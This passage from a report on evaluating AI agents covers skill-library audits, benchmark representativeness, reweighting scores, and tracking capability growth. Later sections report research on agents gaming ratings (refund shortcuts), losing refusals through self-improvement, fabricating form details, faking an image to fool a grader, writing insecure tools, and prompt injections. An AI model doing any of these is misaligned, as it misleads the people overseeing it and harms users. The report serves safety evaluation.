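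Another limitation is that the system never rechecks old skills. During training on ALFWorld the library grew from 58 skills to 118, and Yang and colleagues leave deletion to future work. Each skill passed its test when the agent wrote it, but a later skill may have made it unnecessary. With only four probes, a change with no real effect could also pass by luck.

### Merging duplicates

Near-duplicate skills interfere with skill selection more than unrelated ones do. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.5's selection score with 50 unneeded skills in the library was 0.84 when those skills were unrelated to the task and 0.59 when they closely resembled the right one.

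The usual way to find duplicates is to have a program turn each description into a list of numbers and compare the lists. This measures similar wording better than similar function. Guan and colleagues compared the program's similarity scores with a language model's, using descriptions of the skills that their tasks require. "Json file reading" and "jsonl file reading" scored 0.93 with the program but 0.30 with the language model, and the two formats need different procedures. "Cross document reconciliation" and "multi document evidence synthesis" scored only 0.59 with the program but 0.95 with the model. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the program found 249 matching pairs and the model found 876, but less than a fifth of the pairs found by either method were found by both. An auditor should probably use both methods to suggest candidate pairs, then test those pairs.

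*Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes a sensible three-step procedure. The system first takes each skill that helps on some tasks and hurts on others and splits it into two versions, each with a statement of when it applies. It keeps the split only if the agent passes at least as many test tasks with the new library as with the old one. It then retires skills that have little effect, and finally merges near-identical skills by keeping the best of each group. However, retiring before merging risks the mistake described above, in which two copies of a useful skill are both retired because each shows zero lift. It is safer to merge first, or to test likely duplicates as a group.

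Merging and retiring skills may bring only modest gains by themselves. In *SkillOps* (2026), an agent's success rate fell from 79.5% to 71.9% without routine maintenance of its library. Repairing broken skills and adding checks accounted for more of the benefit than merging or retiring did.

### Comparing the library with the intended tasks

The auditor can now note which skills have lift on each intended task. Skills with no lift on any of them are candidates for archiving. Intended tasks that the agent fails both with and without its library are gaps, and they lower recall however good the existing skills are.

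Gaps turned out to be the main weakness of the agent in *MUSE-Autoskill*. Lin and colleagues ran it on 75 SkillsBench tasks, five times each, using GPT-5.5. It first attempted every task without skills. When an attempt was good enough to learn from, it wrote a skill based on it, and the researchers then ran the same task again with that skill. The agent produced usable skills for 47 tasks. The other 28 counted as zero:

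| Condition | 47 covered tasks | All 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 74.92% | 46.95% |
| Skills written by people | 81.17% | 59.67% |
| Skills written by the agent | 85.24% | 53.42% |

The agent scored higher with its own skills than with human-written ones on the tasks its skills covered, but lower overall because so many tasks had no skill. Counting those tasks as zero made almost no difference, because the averages imply that the agent scored about 0% on the 28 uncovered tasks when it had no skills, compared with about 24% when it had human-written ones. The agent wrote skills for tasks it could already do at least some of the time, while the human-written skills also helped with tasks it couldn't do at all. An owner whose most important task is among those 28 would gain nothing from this library.

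The 85.24% also comes from repeating the tasks on which the agent had based its skills. This is good evidence that the agent can record a solution and make it more reliable. On one task, designing a cruise-control system, success rose from two runs in five to all five. But the score is much weaker evidence that the skills would help with new tasks of the same kind, which is what most users need.

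The skills did work for a different agent. Hermes, which used the same language model with different surrounding software, went from 59.0% to 82.8% on the covered tasks with them, but only to 64.3% with the human-written ones. An owner can therefore judge a library partly by testing it with another agent.

Skills can also save tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The agent's own skills reduced a typical run on the covered tasks from 579,000 tokens to 499,000. Writing a skill took about 364,000 tokens, and it takes roughly five uses to save that many. A skill for a task that comes up once a year would be worth writing only if it improved the results.

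The auditor should also read the files that have no uses and no lift, because a script that exports clients' bank details would have neither until the agent first ran it.

### Testing the instructions inside a skill

A skill file may contain dozens of instructions, and a successful task may involve only a few of them. For example, an agent could use a PDF skill many times just to extract text and never use the instructions for filling in forms. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) measure how much of a skill a set of tasks tests. They turn each instruction into a condition and a required action, such as "When adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, the agent shall use Excel formulas". A language model proposes these statements and people correct them.

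A second language model then compares each statement with a record of what the agent did. If the condition never arose, the statement is not covered. If it did arise, the agent gets a pass for taking the required action and a fail otherwise. Coverage is the share of instructions that the runs tested, whatever the result:

coverage = (passes + fails) / (passes + fails + not covered)

Opening the file isn't enough for coverage, and neither is a claim by the agent that it followed the instruction.

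Tan and colleagues applied this to 87 SkillsBench tasks and their 202 skill files, which yielded 4,283 different statements. They ran five combinations of model and agent software three times each. Average coverage ranged from 38.66% to 45.51%, so on average more than half of the statements went untested. Agents that passed more tasks didn't necessarily test more statements. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest coverage but passed 52.87% of the tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest coverage and passed 40.23%.

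The measurements are reasonably reliable. In a sample of 359 cases, two people agreed 98% of the time about whether a statement was covered, and the language model agreed with them 89% of the time. Correcting the model's mistakes could change the coverage figures by some percentage points, but probably wouldn't show that these tasks test nearly everything in the files.

Low coverage also bears on a disagreement about SkillsBench. Liu and colleagues argue that its human-written skills are too closely tailored to the tasks. They cite three skills for finding flood days, which supply the data source, the web address for flood thresholds and the code for counting the days. Tan and colleagues say the skills come from public collections and are meant for general use. The flood example may not be typical, because the tasks should have used more of the files' contents if most of the files were disguised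 solutions. Still, a benchmark with some skills this closely tailored will overstate the lift that an ordinary library provides.

Failures help auditors distinguish a bad skill from a good one that the agent ignored. Tan and colleagues took failed tasks, found the instructions that the agent had broken, and changed the files only to make those instructions more prominent. On average, 16% of the failed tasks then succeeded, ranging from 7% for the weakest model to 31% for GPT-5.5. Some might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. But where emphasis alone fixed the problem, the skill already contained the right knowledge, and an audit that deleted it because it hadn't improved results would have lost that knowledge.

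When no run has tested an instruction, the auditor has to check whether the intended uses require it. Suppose the accounting firm's spreadsheet skill has an untested section on converting foreign currencies. If all the firm's clients trade in one currency, the section is unnecessary and the auditor can remove it. If two clients send invoices from abroad every spring, the auditor should write a test task with a foreign invoice before deciding whether the section is any good.

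## Checking whether agent task suites represent the intended work

Researchers and companies have published dozens of task suites, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. Looking up an agent's average score on a suite takes less time than writing test tasks for a single firm, but the average measures relevance only if the suite's mix of tasks resembles the intended use.

Suppose a suite for accountants contains 80 tax returns, 10 expense reports and 10 client emails. An agent completes 90% of the returns, 30% of the reports and 50% of the emails, so it completes 80% of the suite. The small accounting firm from the skill-library audit gives expense reports a weight of 0.70, emails 0.25 and returns 0.05, so it can expect the agent to complete only 38% of its work.

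To check a suite, an assessor sorts its tasks into the types on the owner's list, then compares each type's share of the suite with its share of the intended work. Sorting is the difficult part because each suite has its own task labels or none.

### Mapping 72,342 tasks to occupations

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, sorted the tasks of 43 suites into one common set of categories. The categories come from O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in 1,016 occupations, so the interests of agent developers didn't shape them. The researchers worked as follows:

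1. They built two trees of categories. One divides work by domain, starting with 23 job families such as legal work and branching into occupations and typical tasks. The other divides it by skill, which here means an activity that many jobs share, such as getting information. It ends in 41 activities.
2. The suites contain 72,342 tasks, many of them nearly alike. From the large suites the researchers drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added few new categories, which left 10,288 tasks.
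3. They gave GPT-5 the instructions for each task and the list of categories, and asked for every category that applied.
4. They calculated coverage.
5. They compared each category's share of the tasks with the number of Americans who do that work and with their total pay.

The formula for coverage is

coverage = categories with at least one task / all categories

People who checked a sample of the language model's sorting agreed with it about nine times in ten. The paper's main text gives 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills, while an appendix gives 92% and 93%. Many disagreements came from vague tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing.

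Together, the 43 suites covered 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills. These percentages equal 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields had very few tasks even though much of their work happens on computers:

| Job family | Digital share of the work | Share of suite examples |
|---|---|---|
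| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The skills were just as lopsided, with tasks clustered around getting information and working with computers. These activities account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when jobs are weighted by how important the activity is to them. Few tasks involved dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to developers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check.

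The smallest shares are rough. With one label in ten in dispute, a field listed at 0.3% could have two or three times as many tasks, though it would still be much smaller than computing. The shares also depend on the sampling. The researchers took about 300 tasks from most of the large suites, so a suite with 16,833 tasks counts about as much as one with 300. The shares also don't account for how widely developers use each suite.

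The study is of little help to the owner of a robot arm because it includes only two suites of physical work. Most robotics benchmarks test movements such as grasping or present goals as pictures, and neither is easy to match to an occupation.

### Covering a task type without weighting it properly

One task is enough to cover a category. The accountants' suite covers all three of the firm's task types, so its coverage is 100%, yet its average is more than twice what the firm can expect. A simple measure of the difference is

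mismatch = ½ × Σ | w(k) − s(k) |

where w(k) is the owner's weight for task type k and s(k) is that type's share of the suite. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For the accounting firm it is ½ × (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.75) = 0.75, which means that three quarters of the suite's weight is in the wrong place.

A suite with more tasks doesn't necessarily represent the intended work better. WebShop, a simulated online shop with 12,251 tasks, covers 8.7% of the domains in the study by Wang and colleagues, while GDPval, a suite of office work with 220 tasks, covers 47.8%.

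Even a suite with the right shares may contain only simplified versions of the work. Filling in one box on a tax return belongs to the same category as preparing the whole return. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured complexity. They reconstructed the steps an agent took from its log, grouping clicks and keystrokes into meaningful actions, and counted the steps. They then defined an agent's autonomy as

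autonomy = highest complexity k at which the success rate is at least H

where H is the reliability the user needs, such as 80%. Outside computing, business and office work, few of the tasks in the logs had a complexity above 6.

The definition works best if agents become steadily less reliable as tasks get longer. If an agent falls short of H at five steps but reaches it at nine, its autonomy is still nine. An assessor should look at the whole curve of reliability against task length, and check that the suite's tasks roughly match the owner's in length and amount of guidance.

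### Four ideas of which work to represent

The designers of the best-known suites disagree about which work an agent ought to be able to do.

OpenAI built GDPval around economic value, drawing its tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design the tasks, and a typical one is to produce a spreadsheet or slide deck from a set of reference files. The original test compares the agent's work with a professional's. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks to compare models with each other, and converts the results into Elo ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1866, in a ranking that includes models released up to November 2026. Two others are within ten points, and the margin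 of error is about 26, so there is no clear winner. The rating also doesn't measure how often the work would be good enough for an employer to use.

The Remote Labor Index represents paid freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and floor plans. Its designers collected 550 finished projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. A project took a professional 28.9 hours on average. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the original. When Mazeika et al. (2025) introduced the suite in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 now leads with 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though Clark's *Import AI 464* (July 2026) gives 16.1%. Some of the improvement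 may be due to more generous conditions, because the spending limit per project rose from $30 to $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent now criticises the work before submission.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) represents work that people want to hand over to AI. It is based on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to take over each of their duties. Li, Feng and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above 3 and chose among them by total wages. The benchmark contains 130 tasks in 35 occupations.

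JobBench's task for journalists is based on what reporters most wanted help with, which was checking facts against source documents. The agent must reconcile several years of water-quality data, federal guidance and health records. The GDPval task supplies the sources and asks for an edited article, so an editor who needs a fact-checker would learn more from JobBench.

In JobBench's first results, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 45.9%. Meta has since announced that its Muse Spark 1.1 came first, according to ACTION's *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*. Once companies advertise their scores on a suite, they have a reason to train for it, and their models' performance on its tasks may become less typical of what the models can do.

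SWE-bench covers only software. In each of its 2,294 tasks, an agent must fix a reported problem in public code. Developers have since released harder versions because agents improved so quickly. Qubrid's *Muse Glimmer benchmarks* lists two fairly small models (about 30 billion parameters each) that solve 76% and 77% of SWE-bench Verified, a curated version, and about half of the harder SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified therefore has little room left to separate the best models. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a newer test that uses private company code, which agents can't have seen on the internet. Claude Fable 5.1 led it in September 2026 with 38.8%, but the test has only ten tasks.

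| Suite | Work it represents | Tasks | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Economically valuable office work | 220 | Claude Opus 5.5, Elo 1866 (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 240 | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% (July 2026) |
| JobBench | Duties that workers want to delegate | 130 | Claude Opus 4.7, 45.9% (first results, 2026) |
| Real-SWE | Changes to private company code | 10 | Claude Fable 5.1, 38.8% (September 2026) |

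#### Why two suites of paid work disagree

In late 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, while judges of GDPval preferred the best model's work in 47% of cases. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap partly to GDPval's detailed instructions, since the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index come with clients' looser descriptions. Those projects are also longer and include video and three-dimensional models. An owner can choose between the suites by looking at a few real requests. If staff write a page of instructions and attach the right files, GDPval is the closer match.

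Both suites leave out a lot of ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index excludes anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring or customer service. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect agents that score higher on these suites to be more useful, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could do a whole job.

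JobBench kept a candidate task only if several agents had, between them, met more than 90% of its grading criteria. This filter removes faulty tasks, but it also removes work that no current agent can do, even if people badly want to delegate it. Usage logs also underrepresent such work.

The grading matters as well. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. It then accepted far too many projects from two newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a grader could notice only by opening the three-dimensional model. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Li and colleagues also use a language model to grade JobBench. A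 stronger model gave almost the same scores, but two automated judges can make the same mistake. Scores from automated judges are safer for comparing agents than for predicting how much of their work a firm could use.

### Reweighting a suite to one firm's work

If a suite reports results by task type, an assessor can often correct for a bad mix of tasks without running new tests. The assessor calculates use-weighted competence as before, using the agent's average score on each type of task as its competence.

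JobBench publishes scores by field, so it can serve as a real example. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running in the company's Codex software, averages 38.9. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, averages 36.7. Suppose a small engineering firm wants help with engineering, computing, management and office work, and gives them these weights:

| Field | Firm's weight | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
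| Architecture and engineering | 0.4 | 35.9 | 38.8 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.2 | 34.6 | 38.0 |
| Management | 0.2 | 23.5 | 29.2 |
| Office and administration | 0.2 | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| **Reweighted score** | | **34.9** | **38.4** |
| Published average | | 38.9 | 36.7 |

GPT-5.4 leads on the published average but trails in all four fields the firm cares about. Its lead comes from finance, the arts, and a mixed group that includes law and sales.

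The method of averaging also affects the result. The paper averages over tasks, but JobBench's website also gives scores for each occupation. If every occupation counts equally within its field, GPT-5.4 leads in office work by 46 to 41. Opus 4.6 still leads in the firm's overall result, by 36.8 to 33.0. Within engineering, the gap between the models varies by occupation, which could matter. They are almost level on civil engineers' work, at 53 and 52, but Opus 4.6 leads by 52 to 36 on mechanical engineers' work.

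The software around the model has a larger effect. Li and colleagues also ran both models in OpenClaw, an agent program that works with models from different companies. Opus 4.6 has the higher published average there (36.6 to 33.1), but GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead with the firm's weights (35.7 to 35.2). Both rankings reverse the earlier ones. The firm should therefore look up scores for the combination of model and software it plans to use. If its agent has also written its own skill library, no published score applies, and the assessor has to run the suite with that library.

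Newer models can have equally uneven strengths. GDPx is a suite of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 26 November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best overall result but was bad at software engineering. A software company that chose a model by its overall result might well choose the wrong one.

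#### The loss of precision

Reweighting makes the score depend heavily on task types that the suite may hardly test. In the accountants' suite, ten expense reports would carry 70% of the weight. If scores vary about equally within each type, a suite with n(k) tasks of type k is only as informative as a perfectly matched suite of this size:

effective number of tasks = 1 / Σ ( w(k)² / n(k) )

For the accounting firm, this number is about 18, although the suite has 100 tasks. Adding 50 tax returns would hardly change the number, but adding 10 expense reports would raise it to about 32.

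JobBench also has too few tasks per occupation. The scores above come from its main set of 65 tasks, fewer than two per occupation, so the engineering firm's 3.5-point gap in favour of Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance. The gap is a reason for the firm to try both agents on its own work before paying for either.

### When an intended task has no examples

No weighting can make up for a missing task type. Suppose the engineering firm also wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers by phone and gives that work a fifth of the total weight. JobBench's tasks consist of files in a folder, so none involves a live conversation.

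The easiest response is to drop the phone calls and scale up the other weights so that they add up to 1 again. This leaves the scores at 34.9 and 38.4, but it assumes without justification that each agent negotiates exactly as well as it does everything else.

Reporting a range is more honest. The tested work has a weight of 0.8, so it contributes 30.7 points to Opus 4.6's total. The phone calls could add 0 to 20 points, so the total could be anywhere from 30.7 to 50.7. For GPT-5.4 the range is 27.9 to 47.9. GPT-5.4 would be the better choice overall if it scored at least 14 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the phone calls, which is entirely possible. Studying the suite further can't show which model is better overall, so the assessor should write some phone tasks.

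The O*NET catalogue is a good place to look for missing tasks, because it describes each occupation's duties whether or not agents can do them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, derived more than 6,000 tasks from it and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. A firm could do the same for its own few occupations and ask its staff to judge the results. Mertens and colleagues used only text tasks that a language model could attempt, so copying their set would leave out the phone calls again.

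A suite without phone tasks also can't show that an agent has learned to make unwanted phone calls. Finding skills the suite doesn't test requires different monitoring.

### Watching an agent do one real project

A suite can mislead even when its mix of tasks is right. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks both overstate and understate what agents can do.

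Task suites overstate an agent's ability to do its intended work because developers can train for any task precise enough to grade automatically. Test questions also leak into training data, and real requests are messier. Task suites also understate this ability because an agent may fail for an incidental reason, such as a website's check that the visitor is human. Evaluators who run hundreds of tasks can't step in each time or afford a large budget for every attempt.

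Kapoor and colleagues recommend supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations," in which an agent gets one or a few long tasks in a real setting with live services. People help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested and record each intervention. Afterwards, they read the logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

For their first trial, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork, such as certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's questionnaires, than in the programming. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

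People intervened five times. Four of these interventions were unavoidable because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth was needed because the agent had lost track of where its login details were. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms instead of asking for a real one. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing. A pass-or-fail score would have missed both the invented number and the broken switch. An accounting firm would want to know that its assistant makes up missing details on official forms.

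The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Setting up the trial also took eight hours of somebody's time. Other projects have cost far more; an experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000. Somebody who understands the field also has to read the logs, which can run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

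A few trials can show an evaluator that an agent can succeed, but not how often to expect success. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time can still pass a single trial, so one success is weak evidence of reliability. The evaluator also can't rank agents from a few trials, because the same agent may do much better or worse on a second attempt. Because websites change, nobody can repeat the test exactly a year later.

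Live settings carry their own risks. Kapoor and colleagues mention another project, AI Village, in which agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, and they recommend having a second agent watch for such behaviour as it happens.

An open-world trial covers too few tasks to replace a suite. It helps most with the one or two intended uses that have the largest weights, particularly if they involve people who reply late or forget to attach a receipt. The accounting firm might use a reweighted suite to choose two candidate agents, then let each prepare one month's expense reports while a staff member checks every entry.

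### Whether employment and wages are the right weights

Wang and colleagues compare suites with employment and with total pay (employment multiplied by the typical salary). These are sensible weights for estimating how much of a national economy agents could affect. The figures are public, they cover work that agents can't yet do, and nobody chose them to make a product look good.

Employment and pay are poor weights for a single owner. An accounting firm gains little from an agent whose skills match the US labour market, because most of that market is not accounting. Employment figures also include physical work that a software agent can't do, although an assessor can partly correct for this by counting only the digital share of each job. Pay-based weights undercount low-paid activities, such as personal care, however much people depend on them.

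Employment shares may also understate the importance of skills that are used for work in other fields. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that software can speed up work in many of these fields. An agent that writes a script to reconcile two sets of accounts is using programming to do finance, so the share of people who work in computing and mathematics, 7.6%, is a poor guide to how often agents will use programming this way. They argue, however, that general programming suites miss much of what is specific to other fields. JobBench offers a little support for this. GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 specialised for programming, averaged 26.0, while the ordinary version averaged 34.3 when run in the same software. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that an owner shouldn't take a programming score as evidence of skill at office work.

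*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) rejects economy-wide weights for a different reason. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models are worth their high cost, so they consider it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from the O*NET catalogue. Their suite deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. It may be a good way to track the progress of the most advanced models, and investors may find it more informative than an average over all occupations, but an insurance office would learn very little from it.

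JobBench asks workers what they would like to delegate, which comes closest to capturing intended use as those workers see it. Their employers or customers may want something else, and a survey of reporters in general may not reflect what reporters at one newspaper want.

All these weights also go out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting as the use of AI grows, and that clients are combining tasks in new ways. The Remote Labor Index's projects also come from Upwork, but date from 2025 or earlier. If clients now give the simpler jobs to AI and hire freelancers for the rest, a suite based on the older projects will gradually stop resembling what people pay freelancers to do.

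## Watching for growth outside the intended uses

Suppose the accounting firm runs two copies of its assistant for six months and lets both practise between requests. The firm tests them with a suite that matches its work exactly, and both copies improve from 0.80 to 0.85. One has practised only expense reports. The other has improved just as much at the firm's work, but has also learned to solve crosswords and guess clients' passwords. Their scores are equal because the suite doesn't test those two extra skills.

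The gain in use-weighted competence between two dates is

gain = Σ w(i) × (C₂(i) − C₁(i))

where C₁(i) and C₂(i) are the agent's competence at task i on the first and second dates. A skill that no task tests doesn't appear in the sum, and more trials or better weights won't change this. Hazard rooms help with the harms that somebody thought of in advance, but an agent that keeps learning can acquire other skills after the test.

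### Testing each checkpoint with four instruments

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent. The assessor saves one before free practice begins and more at intervals afterwards, then tests each of them in four ways:

1. **The use-weighted suite.** Gains on these tasks are relevant growth.
2. **A fixed set of neutral tasks.** Nobody at the firm asks for them and nobody would object to them. Crosswords and chess problems would do. Gains here may be purposeless growth.
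3. **A set of unwanted abilities.** For the accounting firm, these might include guessing passwords and forging receipts. Gains here may be misdirected growth.
4. **An open search.** The assessor looks for abilities that are on none of the lists, and adds anything important to the second or third set.

The tasks in the first three sets should stay the same at every checkpoint, since otherwise a change in score might come from a change in the tasks. As in the two-phase test, only a copy of the agent should see these tasks.

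The copy has to include everything that can change. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, studied agents that run in OpenClaw and read posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents kept what they learned in six kinds of places, including log files, Python code, skill files and the file that holds their core instructions. An assessor who saved only the language model would miss everything the agents had stored there.

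AI companies already do something similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company generally tests several versions of a model during training. It bases its final judgement of catastrophic risks on the release candidate and the trend across the earlier versions.

For unwanted abilities, the assessor needs to record both whether the agent can do something and whether it will. An agent that refuses to guess a password may still be able to guess it. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has no safeguards. It used the helpful-only version of Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an influence campaign. A firm that buys an agent rarely has access to such a version, but it can test the agent on a similar task that is permitted, such as recovering the password to a test file the firm made.

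### What different patterns of gains suggest

These invented figures are the gains of four agents between two checkpoints:

| Agent | Intended tasks | Neutral tasks | Unwanted abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.15 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| B | +0.02 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| C | +0.15 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| D | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

Agent A seems to have learned what its owner wants. The assessor should still test it on new variants of the intended tasks, in case it has already seen the test tasks and remembered the answers.

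Agent B's gains may be useful even though they look purposeless. If it already scored 0.97 on the intended tasks, it had almost no room to improve on them, and a harder set might reveal progress. The neutral skills may also help with the intended tasks, or may only become useful later.

Agent C has improved at all three kinds of task. It may have practised them all, or it may have practised only the firm's work and improved at the others through transfer. For example, an assistant that learns to write more reliable programs for reconciling accounts could also write better programs for guessing passwords. To test for transfer, the assessor can let a copy of the first checkpoint practise only the intended tasks, for as long as C practised. If this control copy gains 0.13 on the neutral tasks and 0.11 on the unwanted abilities, transfer explains nearly all of C's growth outside the intended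 tasks. If it gains only 0.02 and 0.01, C has been practising something else, and the assessor can check its practice log next.

Agent D's pattern is the most worrying. D may have learned unwanted skills directly, or it may have had them all along and stopped refusing to use them, which is why the assessor needs separate records of ability and willingness. Transfer is also possible if the suite contains too few tasks of the kind that D practised. For example, clients may have started sending locked files and asking the assistant to open them.

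An ability can be unsafe even when it transferred from the agent's intended work, as when an assistant becomes able to guess passwords by becoming a better programmer. Knowing where the ability came from still helps in choosing a remedy. Stopping the agent's free practice would help if that practice caused the growth, but would achieve little if the intended work did.

The assessor also has to allow for chance. With 200 tasks in each set and success rates of around 0.3, the standard error of a gain is about 0.05, so the gains of 0.01 and 0.02 in the table could easily be due to chance. Frequent testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% at each checkpoint, the chance of at least one in 20 checkpoints is 64%. It makes sense to repeat a worrying test with new tasks before acting on the result.

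In the third set, fully mastering one new ability out of 50 raises the average by only 0.02, so the assessor should report each ability separately.

### Misevolution in agents that improve themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful results. The paper studies agents that change one of four parts of themselves: their language model, their memory of past tasks, the tools they write or download, or their workflow (the order of their steps).

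Many of the results concern the loss of safe behaviour. In one method, called Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming tasks, solves them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues ran it for 200 steps and checked every ten steps how safely the model responded to harmful requests. The responses gradually became less safe. The researchers found this kind of decline even when the training data the model generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, which learns to operate a computer by practising what it recently failed at, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

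Memory alone can have a similar effect. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, collecting strategies for fixing software. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these strategies and 54.4% with them.

In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds adjusting how a system of agents writes code, keeping whatever improved its results on ordinary programming tasks. The final workflow looked harmless, as it produced three answers and combined them, often favouring the most detailed one. But the share of harmful requests the system refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Those figures imply that it succeeded on about 85% of the requests it didn't refuse before the change, and 88% afterwards. Its skill at harmful programming had hardly improved, so most of the increase in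 harmful code came from fewer refusals. A firm that tracked only the coding score would have missed this change.

In another memory experiment, an agent developed a new habit, though not a new ability. Shao and colleagues had a simulated customer-service agent handle 100 rounds of requests and save its experiences, and they gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Ten queries is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to test an agent after unusual events as well as on a fixed schedule.

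The experiments with tools come closest to misdirected growth in skills. Each of 25 cases began with an ordinary task, such as unpacking an archive of files, for which the agent might write a reusable tool. The second task was similar but more sensitive. For example, the archive might contain a file path designed to reach a protected part of the computer. Across eight models, agents handled an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. In slightly more than half of these failures the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. An audit that measured only reuse and success might rate such a tool highly.

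Agents that downloaded tools did no better. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the most cautious of six models rejected only 7% of the copies. This result shows poor judgement about other people's code, so it is weak evidence about what the agents had learned.

#### Newer models and a contrary result

Liu and colleagues ran the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. The memory test has 40 cases in four fields. Each case supplies past experiences in which some shortcut earned good feedback, then a new query for which the shortcut would be wrong. These are the shares of unsafe responses without and with the memories for three of the models:

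| Field | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40% → 100% | 50% → 90% | 0% → 0% |
| Service | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Medicine | 0% → 50% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Finance | 0% → 0% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 0% |

The other eight models also responded unsafely to at least 90% of the service queries once they had the memories. With about ten cases per field, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the change in service is too large and consistent to be explained that way. Claude Sonnet 4.5's zeros show that a capable model doesn't have to react this way.

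In the tool tests, between 24% and 56% of the second tasks ended unsafely, depending on the model, and agents accepted 82% to 95% of the projects with malicious code. A written reminder to treat tools as potentially unsafe cut Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious projects from 95% to 3%, but Kimi K2's only from 88% to 87%. A similar reminder about memories did not prevent most of the unsafe service responses. An owner who adds such a reminder therefore has to test whether it works on that agent.

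Self-modification can also make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook for 48 hours and change their own core instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 prompt injections (attacks that hide commands in a web page) on each. The attacks worked less often than before on all four models. For two models the difference was a single attack, but for Qwen3-32B the success rate fell from 53% to 33%. Liu and colleagues found that Moltbook had unusually many posts about security, which probably influenced the agents. A forum full of tips for getting round restrictions might well have had the opposite effect.

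In these experiments, agents refuse less, pick up bad habits and write insecure tools. None of the experiments shows an agent acquiring a dangerous ability that its language model lacked, so an assessor who tested only for new abilities would miss most of these problems.

### Searching for abilities that nobody listed

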